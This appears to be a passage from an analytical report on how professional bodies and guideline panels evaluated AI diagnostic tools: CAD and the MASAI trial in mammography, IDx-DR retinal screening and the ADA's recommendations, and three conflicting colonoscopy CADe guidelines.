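Lehman and colleagues answered several of the objections in 2015. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, and found that CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it could not explain the result.

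Among the 107 radiologists in the study who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but the radiologists may have been less careful when the program left a scan unmarked. Clinics and radiologists were not randomly assigned to use CAD in either study, so unmeasured differences between them could have affected the results. CAD's defenders could also point to the 2008 study by Gromet's group, which, according to AuntMinnie, found that the software made single readers more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls.

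### How the separate fee ended

By then the software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. Lehman told Yee (2015), in *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, that "CAD is a story of getting ahead of ourselves." Fenton called on Congress to end the Medicare payment.

The separate fee ended in January 2017, but for a different reason. CPT Assistant (2017) explains that the American Medical Association's coding system merges services that doctors perform together at least 75% of the time. CAD had become common enough to qualify. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) described the merged codes as "reflecting the current standard of care". After the change, clinics billed the same code whether or not they used the software. The college's *Breast Imaging Frequently Asked Questions Update 2019* (2019) told members that radiologists could choose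 whether to use it.

A survey led by John Keen, a doctor at Cook County's public hospital in Chicago, found that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used CAD in 2008 and 92.3% did in 2016, Radiology Business reported. Keen's group suggested that radiologists valued the software for spotting calcium deposits and either did not know of the negative studies or did not accept them. Liability may also have kept radiologists using CAD. As MedImaging noted in its account of the survey, a court might consider CAD part of the standard of care, which would make it easier to sue a radiologist who switched it off and missed a cancer.

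The college had asked for proof before Medicare paid for CAD, then gave the software the benefit of the doubt once its members owned it. This fits Abbott's account of how professions respond to technology, since CAD left the radiologist in charge and took away none of the work. The fee probably helped, though the radiologist's share was small. Many radiologists also sincerely believed that a second look must catch something, and doctors fear missing a cancer.

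### The Swedish trial

Deep-learning systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. Besides marking spots, they can score a whole examination for cancer risk, and clinics can use the score to decide how many radiologists should read the examination. Clinics can also use the software in place of the second radiologist, or as a third reader that sends suspicious scans for discussion even when both radiologists have cleared them.

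The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the first of these uses in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual two readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software, Transpara version 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's findings as they read.

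The first results came from a safety check on 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial, the detection rate was 29% higher with AI (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000) and the number of readings was 44% lower. A cut of that size means nearly nine in ten examinations had only one human reader.

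These results were much better than anything CAD had achieved in routine use, and they came from a randomised trial. But detection is a surrogate outcome, and some of the extra cancers might have been harmless. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thought the benefit was probably real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm.

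### Why interval cancers are better evidence

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Their number should fall if software finds dangerous tumours earlier, but stay about the same if it mainly finds harmless ones. Researchers can therefore use interval cancers to distinguish between these two possibilities, which they can't do from a higher detection rate alone. The number of interval cancers is still a surrogate measure, since the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths.

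No reader could prevent all interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms from 46 such cases. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been plainly missed, another 22% had shown small but significant signs, and 41% had shown no visible signs.

The MASAI researchers published their interval-cancer results in *The Lancet* in early 2026, after following the women for two years.

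| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading, within a margin set in advance, and the result fell within that margin. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although several headlines announced a 12% cut. Based on the figures in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the plausible range ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

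*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI group also had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports 21% fewer large interval cancers and 27% fewer of the more aggressive subtypes. These differences all favor the AI group, but they come from overlapping subsets of fewer than 200 cases.

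The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, and others perhaps never. Later screening rounds should help show how many are in each group.

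*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of the cancers that emerged between screenings. An upgrade may therefore improve results for cancers that radiologists already find at screening without improving them for cancers that screening misses.

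### What guideline groups advise

The European Commission's breast cancer guideline group, which uses GRADE, has made two recommendations on AI. Its *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as printed in July 2026, suggest that programmes with two readers give those readers AI support, and that programmes do not replace double reading with a single reader supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.

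The group decided on its AI recommendations in July 2023, according to the meeting list on the European Commission's *Working groups* page, before MASAI had published its results. Neither of the two questions it considered covers the approach MASAI tested, in which one reader checks most examinations and two check the riskiest. With evidence so uncertain, the group in effect chose the option that kept both radiologists. That was cautious, but it gave up the labour saving that makes AI attractive to many programmes.

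Ten Italian scientific societies, including the national society of radiologists, adopted both European recommendations and added a third, which allows AI to be used to sort mammograms into those read by one radiologist and those read by two. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that the guidelines are not binding. The societies still advise against replacing the second radiologist with AI. Most women would have only one human reader under either approach, but sorting keeps two radiologists on the scans most likely to show cancer.

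The Italian societies openly acknowledged the shortage of radiologists. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian mammography screening group, told Il Sole 24 Ore in *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* that many regions cannot offer screening to all women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly because they lack staff. With fewer readings per woman, programmes could invite more women. Paola Mantellini, who coordinates Italy's national screening observatory, wanted clinics to monitor the software's accuracy locally. Sweden was still adapting the European guidelines in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines* page.

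The United Kingdom has been more cautious. In 2021 a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, found too little good evidence to let AI replace a radiologist. In February 2025 the government announced EDITH, a trial to test AI in the breast screening programme with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.

The American College of Radiology's 2026 practice parameter covers AI across medical imaging. In a 2020 letter, the college had told the FDA that it was too early for AI to work without a radiologist.

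### One reader or two

In countries where two radiologists read each mammogram, AI can save a great deal of labour and still leave a radiologist looking at every scan. It is worth using even if it only matches the accuracy of two readers, and MASAI suggests it can. Radiologists would lose some of their reading work, but many programmes cannot fill the posts they have. The German screening programme also expects more work as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. These shortages help explain why the Italian radiologists' society could support a change that reduces its members' share of the work.

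An American clinic where one radiologist reads each scan can't use AI to replace a second reader. If it adds AI to the radiologist's work, the software must find more of the dangerous cancers to justify its cost. Letting AI clear some scans alone would save labour but take the radiologist out of those decisions, and MASAI did not test this approach.

MASAI did not test the first option either, because it had no group with a single unaided reader. If AI and one radiologist can match two radiologists, they may well outperform one, but American practice differs in other ways. Swedish women have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, while Medicare pays for one every year. Radiologists in MASAI recalled about 2% of women, compared with 10% or more at the clinics in Fenton's study. Software that works well with radiologists who recall few women could produce many more false alarms when used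 by those who recall more.

Studies of the first generation of software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), are a partial guide to judging newer systems. The 2008 randomized trial of more than 31,000 women compared one reader using CAD with two readers and found that both methods detected almost the same number of cancers. But neither Fenton's study nor Lehman's found a clear benefit from CAD in everyday American practice.

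## Diabetes specialists and automated retinal screening

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. It does this without an eye specialist, whereas in the mammography trials a radiologist still looked at every scan. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, meaning that a clinic can act on its result before any clinician has interpreted the images. Within two years of that authorisation, the American Diabetes Association (ADA), a charity whose members include many of the doctors, nurses and educators who treat diabetes, had accepted such systems as an alternative to ordinary screening.

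### A yearly check that many patients miss

Retinopathy is the most common cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74 in high-income countries, according to the ADA's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of its annual Standards of Care. People can have advanced retinopathy without symptoms, and treatment can often save their sight. In a large trial of laser treatment for the most advanced stage, 15.9% of untreated eyes and 6.4% of treated eyes suffered severe vision loss.

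The ADA therefore recommends that people with type 2 diabetes have an eye examination at diagnosis, and people with type 1 five years after the disease begins. After that, they should have one every year or two if their eyes are healthy and more often if not. An ophthalmologist (an eye doctor) or an optometrist (an eye-care professional without a medical degree) widens the pupils with drops and examines the whole eye. For most patients this means a second appointment at a different office, and many never go. *Federated multimodal AI for precision-equitable diabetes care* reports that fewer than half follow the advice to have a yearly examination. The insurer Anthem cites American estimates ranging from 11% to 71%, with lower rates among minority and underserved patients.

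Before IDx-DR, some clinics photographed the retina and sent the images to a human reader elsewhere. IDx-DR replaces that reader with software. Clinic staff take the photographs, and within minutes the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

### The pivotal trial

The FDA based its decision on a trial led by Michael Abramoff, the ophthalmologist who founded IDx. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Operators took a standard training course before using the system. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, which expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin assessed. The system had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy,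 defined as a set level on a standard severity scale or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

The graders found the disease in 198 people, or 23.8%. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The plausible range for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little under the target. The system obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants.

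This was a much better test than the early laboratory studies of mammography software, because it took place in the kind of clinic that would use the product, on patients who had not been selected for having the disease. It did not measure whether patients kept their sight, but earlier trials had already shown that treatment prevents blindness. There is therefore stronger reason to infer a benefit from detection here than there is with small breast cancers.

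Predictive values measure how likely a patient's result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't. If 1,000 patients take the test and the disease is as common as in the trial, 238 of them have it. The software flags 208 of these and misses 30. Of the 762 without the disease, it clears 691 and wrongly flags 71. A positive result is therefore correct for 208 of 279 people, or 75%, and a negative result for 691 of 721, or 96%. If only 10% of the patients had the disease, the positive predictive value would drop to about 51% and the negative predictive value would rise above 98%.

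A missed case does more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm sends someone for an eye examination that the ADA wants them to have anyway, which is a much smaller harm than a needless biopsy. A missed case may give a patient a reason to skip that examination for another year.

### Whether more patients get examined

The main argument for the software is that it reaches people who would otherwise have no examination. The best evidence comes from *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, which reports a randomised trial of patients aged 8 to 21 at one children's diabetes centre. Researchers assigned 81 patients to an AI examination during their visit and 83 to a referral with some education about why it mattered. Within six months, all of the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

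The 100% figure is less remarkable given that the AI group had the examination on the spot. The follow-up visits are more informative. The software reported an abnormal result for 25 patients, and 16 of them then saw an eye-care provider, compared with about 18 patients in the referral group. Similar numbers of young people therefore saw a provider in both groups, but the 16 in the AI group had an abnormal result that gave them a reason to go.

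The 64% follow-through rate also limits how much good the software can do. In the example of 1,000 patients, 133 of the 208 people correctly flagged would reach a specialist at that rate. If half of the 1,000 had instead gone straight to a specialist who never made a mistake, the specialist would have found 119 cases. More people with the disease still reach a specialist with the camera, but the advantage is far smaller than the difference in completed examinations suggests. Adults may behave differently from teenagers with parents to drive them, and the software's accuracy may differ too, since the youngest person in the pivotal trial was 22.

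Patients also seem more likely to attend a referral appointment if they get their screening result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, describes a Rwandan trial of 275 patients whose photographs suggested disease. Some got the result at once from the AI, while others waited for a human to grade the images. Of those who got it at once, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

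### From "alternative" to recommendation 12.6

In 2017 the ADA held that photographs could help screen for retinopathy but could not replace a comprehensive examination, according to a summary by the American College of Physicians (2017). The ADA did not yet endorse AI for this screening.

AI entered the Standards with the 2020 edition. The ADA changed two recommendations to allow remote reading of photographs or "a validated assessment tool" as ways to improve access (*Summary of Revisions*, 2020). In the supporting text it went further, calling FDA-authorised AI systems "an alternative to traditional screening approaches", as Miliard reported in *ADA says autonomous AI meets diabetes standards of care*. The ADA added that the systems' benefits and best use had "yet to be fully determined", and warned against using them for patients with known retinopathy, previous treatment for it, or symptoms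 of poor vision. IDx publicised the change, and Abramoff called it a significant move toward mainstream use.

For several years the ADA's text contradicted itself. *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (ElSayed, Aleppo and colleagues, 2023) repeated that AI was an alternative, but also said that a trained eye-care professional should interpret the photographs. In the 2024 version, recommendation 12.6 itself named FDA-approved AI algorithms, yet the sentence requiring a professional remained. The ADA resolved the conflict in the 2025 version, which allows approved AI programs to interpret the images and names three of them: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

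The 2026 edition keeps this position. Recommendation 12.6 calls screening programmes "appropriate" if they use remote reading or FDA-approved AI to improve access, and requires them to have a way to get patients promptly to a full eye examination when they need one. The ADA grades the evidence for this recommendation B, which generally means good observational studies, whereas A generally means good randomised trials. The grade does not indicate how strongly the ADA recommends something, and here it covers human and automated reading together, so readers cannot tell how the committee would have graded the evidence for AI alone.

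The ADA still hedges in its 2026 chapter, which repeats the 2020 statement that the benefits and best use of AI screening are not fully determined. The chapter also says that photographs are no substitute for a dilated examination, which patients should have at least initially and then yearly, or more often if their eye-care professional advises it. Taken literally, this means a patient with a clear AI result still needs the appointment that AI screening was meant to make unnecessary. A clinic could instead rely on the passage that calls AI an alternative to traditional screening. The ADA probably means that it prefers the full examination but accepts AI screening for people who would not otherwise get examined, though the chapter doesn't say so plainly.

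The ADA endorses FDA-approved algorithms as a class, which leaves the judgement of each product largely to the regulator. The insurer Triple-S takes a stricter view in its medical policy, concluding that each algorithm needs its own evaluation because a 2021 study found wide differences in performance among seven. The ADA does note that each of the three named systems has published multicentre trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) has since reported three studies of one of these systems, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker, AEYE Health.

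### What eye-care bodies say

In a 2014 statement, before autonomous AI existed, the American Academy of Ophthalmology accepted that validated digital retinal imaging could detect retinopathy well, but not that it could replace an ophthalmologist's examination. Its main reason was that a retinopathy test may miss cataract and glaucoma, which are also more common in people with diabetes. The academy also doubted that photographic screening prevented more vision loss than ordinary care where patients could easily see an ophthalmologist, though it saw great value in it where they couldn't.

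The academy later reviewed the evidence on screening with photographs that people read remotely. According to Review Education Group's *Academy of Ophthalmology Endorses Teleretinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, it found this effective for detecting retinopathy and for screening more patients at reasonable cost, but weaker at detecting swelling at the centre of the retina. This is close to the ADA's position, with more emphasis on what photographs can miss.

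Optometrists have more to lose, because routine eye examinations are a large part of their work. The American Optometric Association (2024) told a congressional subcommittee examining AI in veterans' care that optometrists provide nearly three-quarters of veterans' primary and medical eye care. Review Education Group's *AI Now an ADA Standard*, published in the optometry trade press, called the ADA's first acceptance of AI a "leap of faith." A speaker quoted in Optometric Management's *Emerging Technologies in Eye Care* warned that AI may have done most of its diagnostic work before patients reach the optometrist.

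Optometry bodies elsewhere have welcomed AI in general terms. Optometry Australia's *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Optometry* (2024) supports AI on the basis that it can improve care, benefit the community and enhance optometric practice. Britain's College of Optometrists (2025) supports safe, ethical and evidence-based adoption. The Canadian Association of Optometrists' *Diabetic Retinopathy and Artificial Intelligence Screening* deals directly with retinal screening and stresses that optometrists are well placed to monitor patients and work with their diabetes teams. Abbott's theory would predict this kind of claim from a profession whose routine work a machine can do.

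### The fee for an automated reading

The American Medical Association's billing codes distinguish three ways of reading a retinal photograph. Noridian (2023), a company that processes Medicare claims, lists code 92227 for review by remote clinical staff, 92228 for interpretation by a doctor or other qualified professional, and 92229 for "autonomous analysis and report" at the point of care.

Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price of billing code 92229. Several paid $54.51, the amount the American Academy of Ophthalmology had recommended. When the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio declined to match it, the academy objected that the lower price could slow patients' access and reduce payments to ophthalmologists who used the software, according to the academy's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*.

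A national price followed in 2022. Officials concluded that Medicare's usual method, which adds up costs such as staff time and equipment, did not properly capture the cost of the software. They instead used the value of another eye-care code, about $46. Digital Diagnostics (2021), formerly IDx, welcomed the decision as a step towards equal access across the country.

In 2026 Medicare pays $46.76 for an automated reading, $30.39 for a doctor's and $18.70 for a staff review, according to Corcoran Consulting Group's *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates* (2026). Medicare generally won't pay for two of these readings for the same patient on the same day. The payment for an automated reading has to cover the software as well as the staff and camera, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Medicare considers it better than a doctor's reading.

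The fee gives primary care clinics a reason to do the test themselves. AEYE Health says in its marketing that a clinic earns about $45 to $55 per AI examination and nothing when it refers the patient elsewhere. The company adds that more completed examinations will raise the clinic's scores on quality measures, which increasingly affect what insurers pay.

Even so, use seems to be limited. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker of LumineticsCore as reporting that more than 1,000 clinics have it, but that figure does not measure how many patients each clinic tests. A headline in Medscape's *Diabetic Microvascular Complications* section calls AI retinopathy screening "underused" in the United States. A clinic has to buy or lease a camera, train staff and pay for the software, which may be hard to justify at $46.76 a test if it sees few people with diabetes.

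### Who is liable for a missed case

A radiologist who misses a cancer while using software remains responsible for the reading. With autonomous AI, no person is responsible for the reading. The primary care doctor who orders the test usually lacks the training to check the result, and might refuse to use the system if they could be sued for its mistakes.

The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this by accepting liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Accepting liability gives the company a financial reason to get the readings right, and probably made the product easier to sell. But a contract between a company and a clinic settles who ultimately pays, and does not stop a patient from suing the doctor as well. It also might not protect a clinic that tested an unsuitable patient, or that received a correct warning and never arranged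 the referral. Arranging referrals remains the clinic's job, and the ADA's condition about referral pathways concerns this work.

### Whether the endorsement came easily because others read the images

The ADA may have accepted automated screening because its members mostly refer patients for eye examinations rather than perform them. The software takes no work from diabetes specialists and helps with an examination their patients often miss. Radiologists, who are paid to read images, had objected to autonomous AI.

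The explanation is partly right. Primary care and diabetes clinics stood to benefit from the software at little risk to themselves, and the ADA recognised it within two years of its authorisation. But eye specialists had a part in the ADA's deliberations, and ophthalmologists helped write its 2017 position statement on retinopathy. The ADA also took until 2025 to remove the sentence reserving interpretation for professionals, which suggests it was more cautious, or at least less hasty, than a body simply pursuing its members' interests.

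Ophthalmologists' conduct is harder to explain this way. They do read retinal images, yet their academy recommended a price for automated reading and complained when a contractor paid less. The reason may be that most of their income comes from treating disease and little from screening healthy eyes. According to the 2026 chapter, most patients on two of the common drugs for retinal swelling need an injection every four to eight weeks in the first year. Software that finds more disease sends ophthalmologists more of these patients. It can also free up their time. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) found that AI made specialist clinics in Bangladesh more productive, though Abramoff had a financial interest in the result. There are also too few specialists to screen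 everyone. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* estimates that the world has 233,000 ophthalmologists and 589 million people with diabetes, or about 2,500 for each ophthalmologist.

SEDASYS, by contrast, would have taken low-risk patients from anesthesiologists and sent them nothing in return. Who reads the images therefore matters less than whether the machine takes away paid work that the specialists want to keep.

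The medical case for IDx-DR was also easier to accept. The system had met preset targets in the clinics where it would be used, and for many patients the realistic alternative was no examination. A missed case of retinopathy can often be caught at the next test, whereas a sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. The evidence and the ADA's interests both favored acceptance, so the decision cannot show which mattered more.

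Optometrists would provide a better test because they do many of the routine examinations but generally do not give the injections, so they would lose work and gain little treatment work in return. For now, they and the ophthalmologists can point out that the software checks for one disease while a full examination covers the whole eye. If a future system could detect glaucoma and cataract as reliably as retinopathy, that argument would be much weaker, and optometry bodies would have to decide whether to welcome a system that does much of the work of a routine visit.

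## Three verdicts on AI in colonoscopy from the same evidence

In March 2025, three guideline panels published advice on AI that helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. All three had the same trials and the same computer model of the long-term effects. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommended the software. A panel convened by *The BMJ*, a medical journal, weakly recommended against it. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation. The software leaves the doctor in charge, as mammography software usually does, so the panels had to decide whether finding more polyps was worth the trouble it causes, rather than whether a machine should replace a specialist.

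### What the software finds

Most bowel cancers start as adenomas, a type of polyp that can take about ten years to turn into cancer, according to SciTechDaily. Doctors remove the adenomas they see during a colonoscopy, but they miss about a quarter of growths. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

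The usual measure of how well a doctor performs colonoscopies is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with low rates are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. Professional societies recently raised their target for the rate from 25% to 35%, according to *Dispatches from the GUILD Conference, Series #72* (2026). Software that increases detection therefore helps a doctor meet the target, whether or not it prevents cancer.

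Computer-assisted detection software increases adenoma detection, at least in trials. The European statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), summarises a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. Examinations with the software took about half a minute longer.

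Most of the extra adenomas were small. Doctors found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy with the software, but only about 0.01 more advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal-looking kind most likely to become cancer, and the true increase in advanced adenomas could have been zero. The share of patients with an advanced adenoma or an advanced serrated lesion (a flat growth that is easy to overlook) rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors also found polyps that could never have become cancer in 34.0% of patients with the software, compared with 28.8% without it.

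Another weakness is that the doctors in most of the trials knew when the software was on, and may have looked more carefully because of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* notes one exception, a trial that gave the control group a sham system so that nobody could tell which system was in use.

### From polyps to cancers

None of the 44 trials measured cancers or deaths. To estimate them, the panels used a model described by Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. The model simulates groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years and assumes they all attend every examination. It converts the increase in adenoma detection found in the trials into cancers prevented, using an observational study that linked doctors' detection rates to their patients'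 later cancers.

For people who have a colonoscopy as their screening test, the model predicts 824 cancers per 100,000 without the software and 713 with it. That is 111 fewer, or about 11 per 10,000, so some 900 people would need a colonoscopy with AI to prevent one cancer. The plausible range runs from 430 fewer cancers to 210 more. The guidelines also give the model's estimate for deaths, which fall from 15 to 13 per 10,000, with a range from 10 fewer to 18 more. (One sentence in the European statement has the 15 and the 13 the wrong way round, but the table beside it is correct.)

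The burden is much more certain than the benefit. Patients who have had adenomas removed often need surveillance, meaning further colonoscopies to check for new growths. In the model, 26,453 people per 100,000 are under surveillance without the software and 32,819 with it. That is 6,366 more people, or about 57 for each of the 111 cancers prevented. The figure would drop to about 15 at the favourable end of the range for cancers prevented, while at the other end the extra surveillance would prevent no cancers.

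These figures are numbers of people. *Same evidence but different recommendations*, a commentary discussed below, describes the 6,366 as additional colonoscopies, but a person under surveillance may have more than one colonoscopy in ten years, so the number of colonoscopies could be higher.

The trade-off differs in programmes that start with a stool test and offer colonoscopy only to people who test positive, as in many European countries. For that group, the model predicts 50 fewer cancers per 100,000 people and 819 more people under surveillance, or about 16 for each cancer prevented. The added burden is smaller because more than half of these patients would need surveillance anyway, but the benefit is also smaller.

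All of this depends on how well the adenoma detection rate works as a surrogate outcome. A doctor with a high rate and no software may be more thorough, and so more likely to notice a dangerous growth that is flat or half-hidden. Software can raise another doctor's rate to the same level mostly by pointing out tiny polyps. If the model assumes the same benefit in both cases, it probably overestimates the number of cancers prevented. But ten years is a short time for a small polyp to become cancer, so some of the benefit may come after the period the model covers.

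Estimates of benefit depend heavily on their assumptions. The review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* reports that a Spanish model predicts seven fewer cancers per 1,000 patients over a lifetime, more than six times the ten-year figure used by the panels, and a saving of about €208 per patient. The three panels judged only detection, but the Spanish model also assumes that the software can identify harmless small polyps, so that doctors can leave some in place and send fewer to the laboratory.

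### Who sat on the panels

In November 2024, the European society asked its members to volunteer for a panel. Applicants needed expertise in colonoscopy and some familiarity with the software, from using or studying it. The society chose 23 of the 94 applicants, from 15 countries. Panelists with a financial interest in companies connected with the software could join the discussion but not vote, which left 20 voters. Four panelists declared ties to endoscopy companies and only three lacked a vote, so at least one of the four could vote.

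*The BMJ* ran its panel with the MAGIC Evidence Ecosystem Foundation, an organisation in Oslo that helps produce guidelines. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 healthcare providers, seven specialists in research methods and three patients on the panel. *The BMJ* and the foundation judged that none had relevant competing interests. Several members belonged to the profession whose tool they were assessing, but the panel did not represent any profession.

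The American panel combined clinicians and methods specialists but had no patients. The association's institute fully funded the guideline. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that one author, Cesare Hassan, was a consultant for Fujifilm and Olympus, which sell endoscopy equipment. Hassan had also worked on the model. Another author did research for one company developing blood tests for cancer and advised two more.

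| | European society | BMJ panel | American association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Weak recommendation for | Weak recommendation against | No recommendation |
| Examinations covered | Screening and surveillance | Any, including for symptoms | Any |
| Panel | Clinicians | Clinicians, methods specialists and patients | Clinicians and methods specialists |
| Cost to the health system | Not among its stated reasons | Left for a later update | Considered |

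### How the panels decided

The European panel met online on 17 December 2024 and voted anonymously the next day. Its members had already agreed that the evidence was too uncertain for a strong recommendation, so they chose between two weak recommendations, each with its reasons stated.

The statement against the software called the effect on cancer very uncertain and the effect on deaths trivial or absent. It said many patients would probably face more colonoscopies, more anxiety about their health and treatment for growths that would never have harmed them, and concluded that most well-informed patients would not want the software. The statement in favor accepted that the benefits were limited and uncertain, but put more weight on the chance of avoiding cancer and death. It concluded that most well-informed patients who had already decided to have a colonoscopy would want the software.

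Thirteen members voted for the software, six voted against it, and one did not vote. If four of the 13 had switched sides, the society would have advised against the software. The 68% majority was enough under the society's rules, but was just below the 70% that the Japanese bowel cancer guidelines described earlier required. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* required more than 80%, and sent statements that fell short back for discussion and a second vote.

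The BMJ panel first advised against the software on the basis of 22 trials, according to an earlier conference abstract by Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues, *Challenges with developing trustworthy, living clinical practice guidelines on artificial intelligence technologies*. The panel kept its position after the number of trials doubled, which makes sense because the new trials measured polyps and the panel's doubts were about cancer. The final guideline considered only what was best for an individual patient. It also allowed that doctors and patients might reasonably decide case by case where the software is available.

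The American association nearly reached the same verdict as the Europeans. Its panel first proposed a conditional recommendation in favor, then withdrew it after considerable feedback during public comment, according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025). The panel still regarded the higher detection rate as an important benefit because the rate is an established measure of quality. But it gave priority to cancers and deaths, and *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025) rated the evidence on those outcomes as very low in certainty. In its announcement, the AGA told clinicians that they "should not feel obligated" to use the software, but encouraged them to start using it as it improves.

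The three verdicts have much the same effect for a doctor who already has the software, since using it and leaving it off are both acceptable. They matter more to a hospital deciding whether to buy it. Larry Kim, then the AGA's president-elect, told GI & Hepatology News that his Denver practice used one system at its affiliated hospitals, where doctors could choose when to turn it on, but had not installed it at its own endoscopy centres, according to The Hospitalist.

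### Do values and membership explain the split?

*Same evidence but different recommendations* (*Endoscopy*, September 2025) attributes the disagreement to uncertainty in the data, different values and the choice of panel members. Kim also pointed to values, and said other bodies could reasonably decide either way.

The explanation fits the three verdicts. The clinician-only panel favored the software, the panel with patients opposed it, and the panel with methods specialists but no patients fell in between. Clinicians who volunteer because they know a tool may also be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. But with only three panels, many other differences between them could explain the verdicts just as well.

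The European panel's members had to vote for or against, while the Americans could decline to make a recommendation, an option some of the 19 European voters might also have preferred. The BMJ panel also considered people having a colonoscopy because of symptoms, whom the European society left out. That difference probably mattered less, since the model covered only screening and gave both panels the same estimate of benefit.

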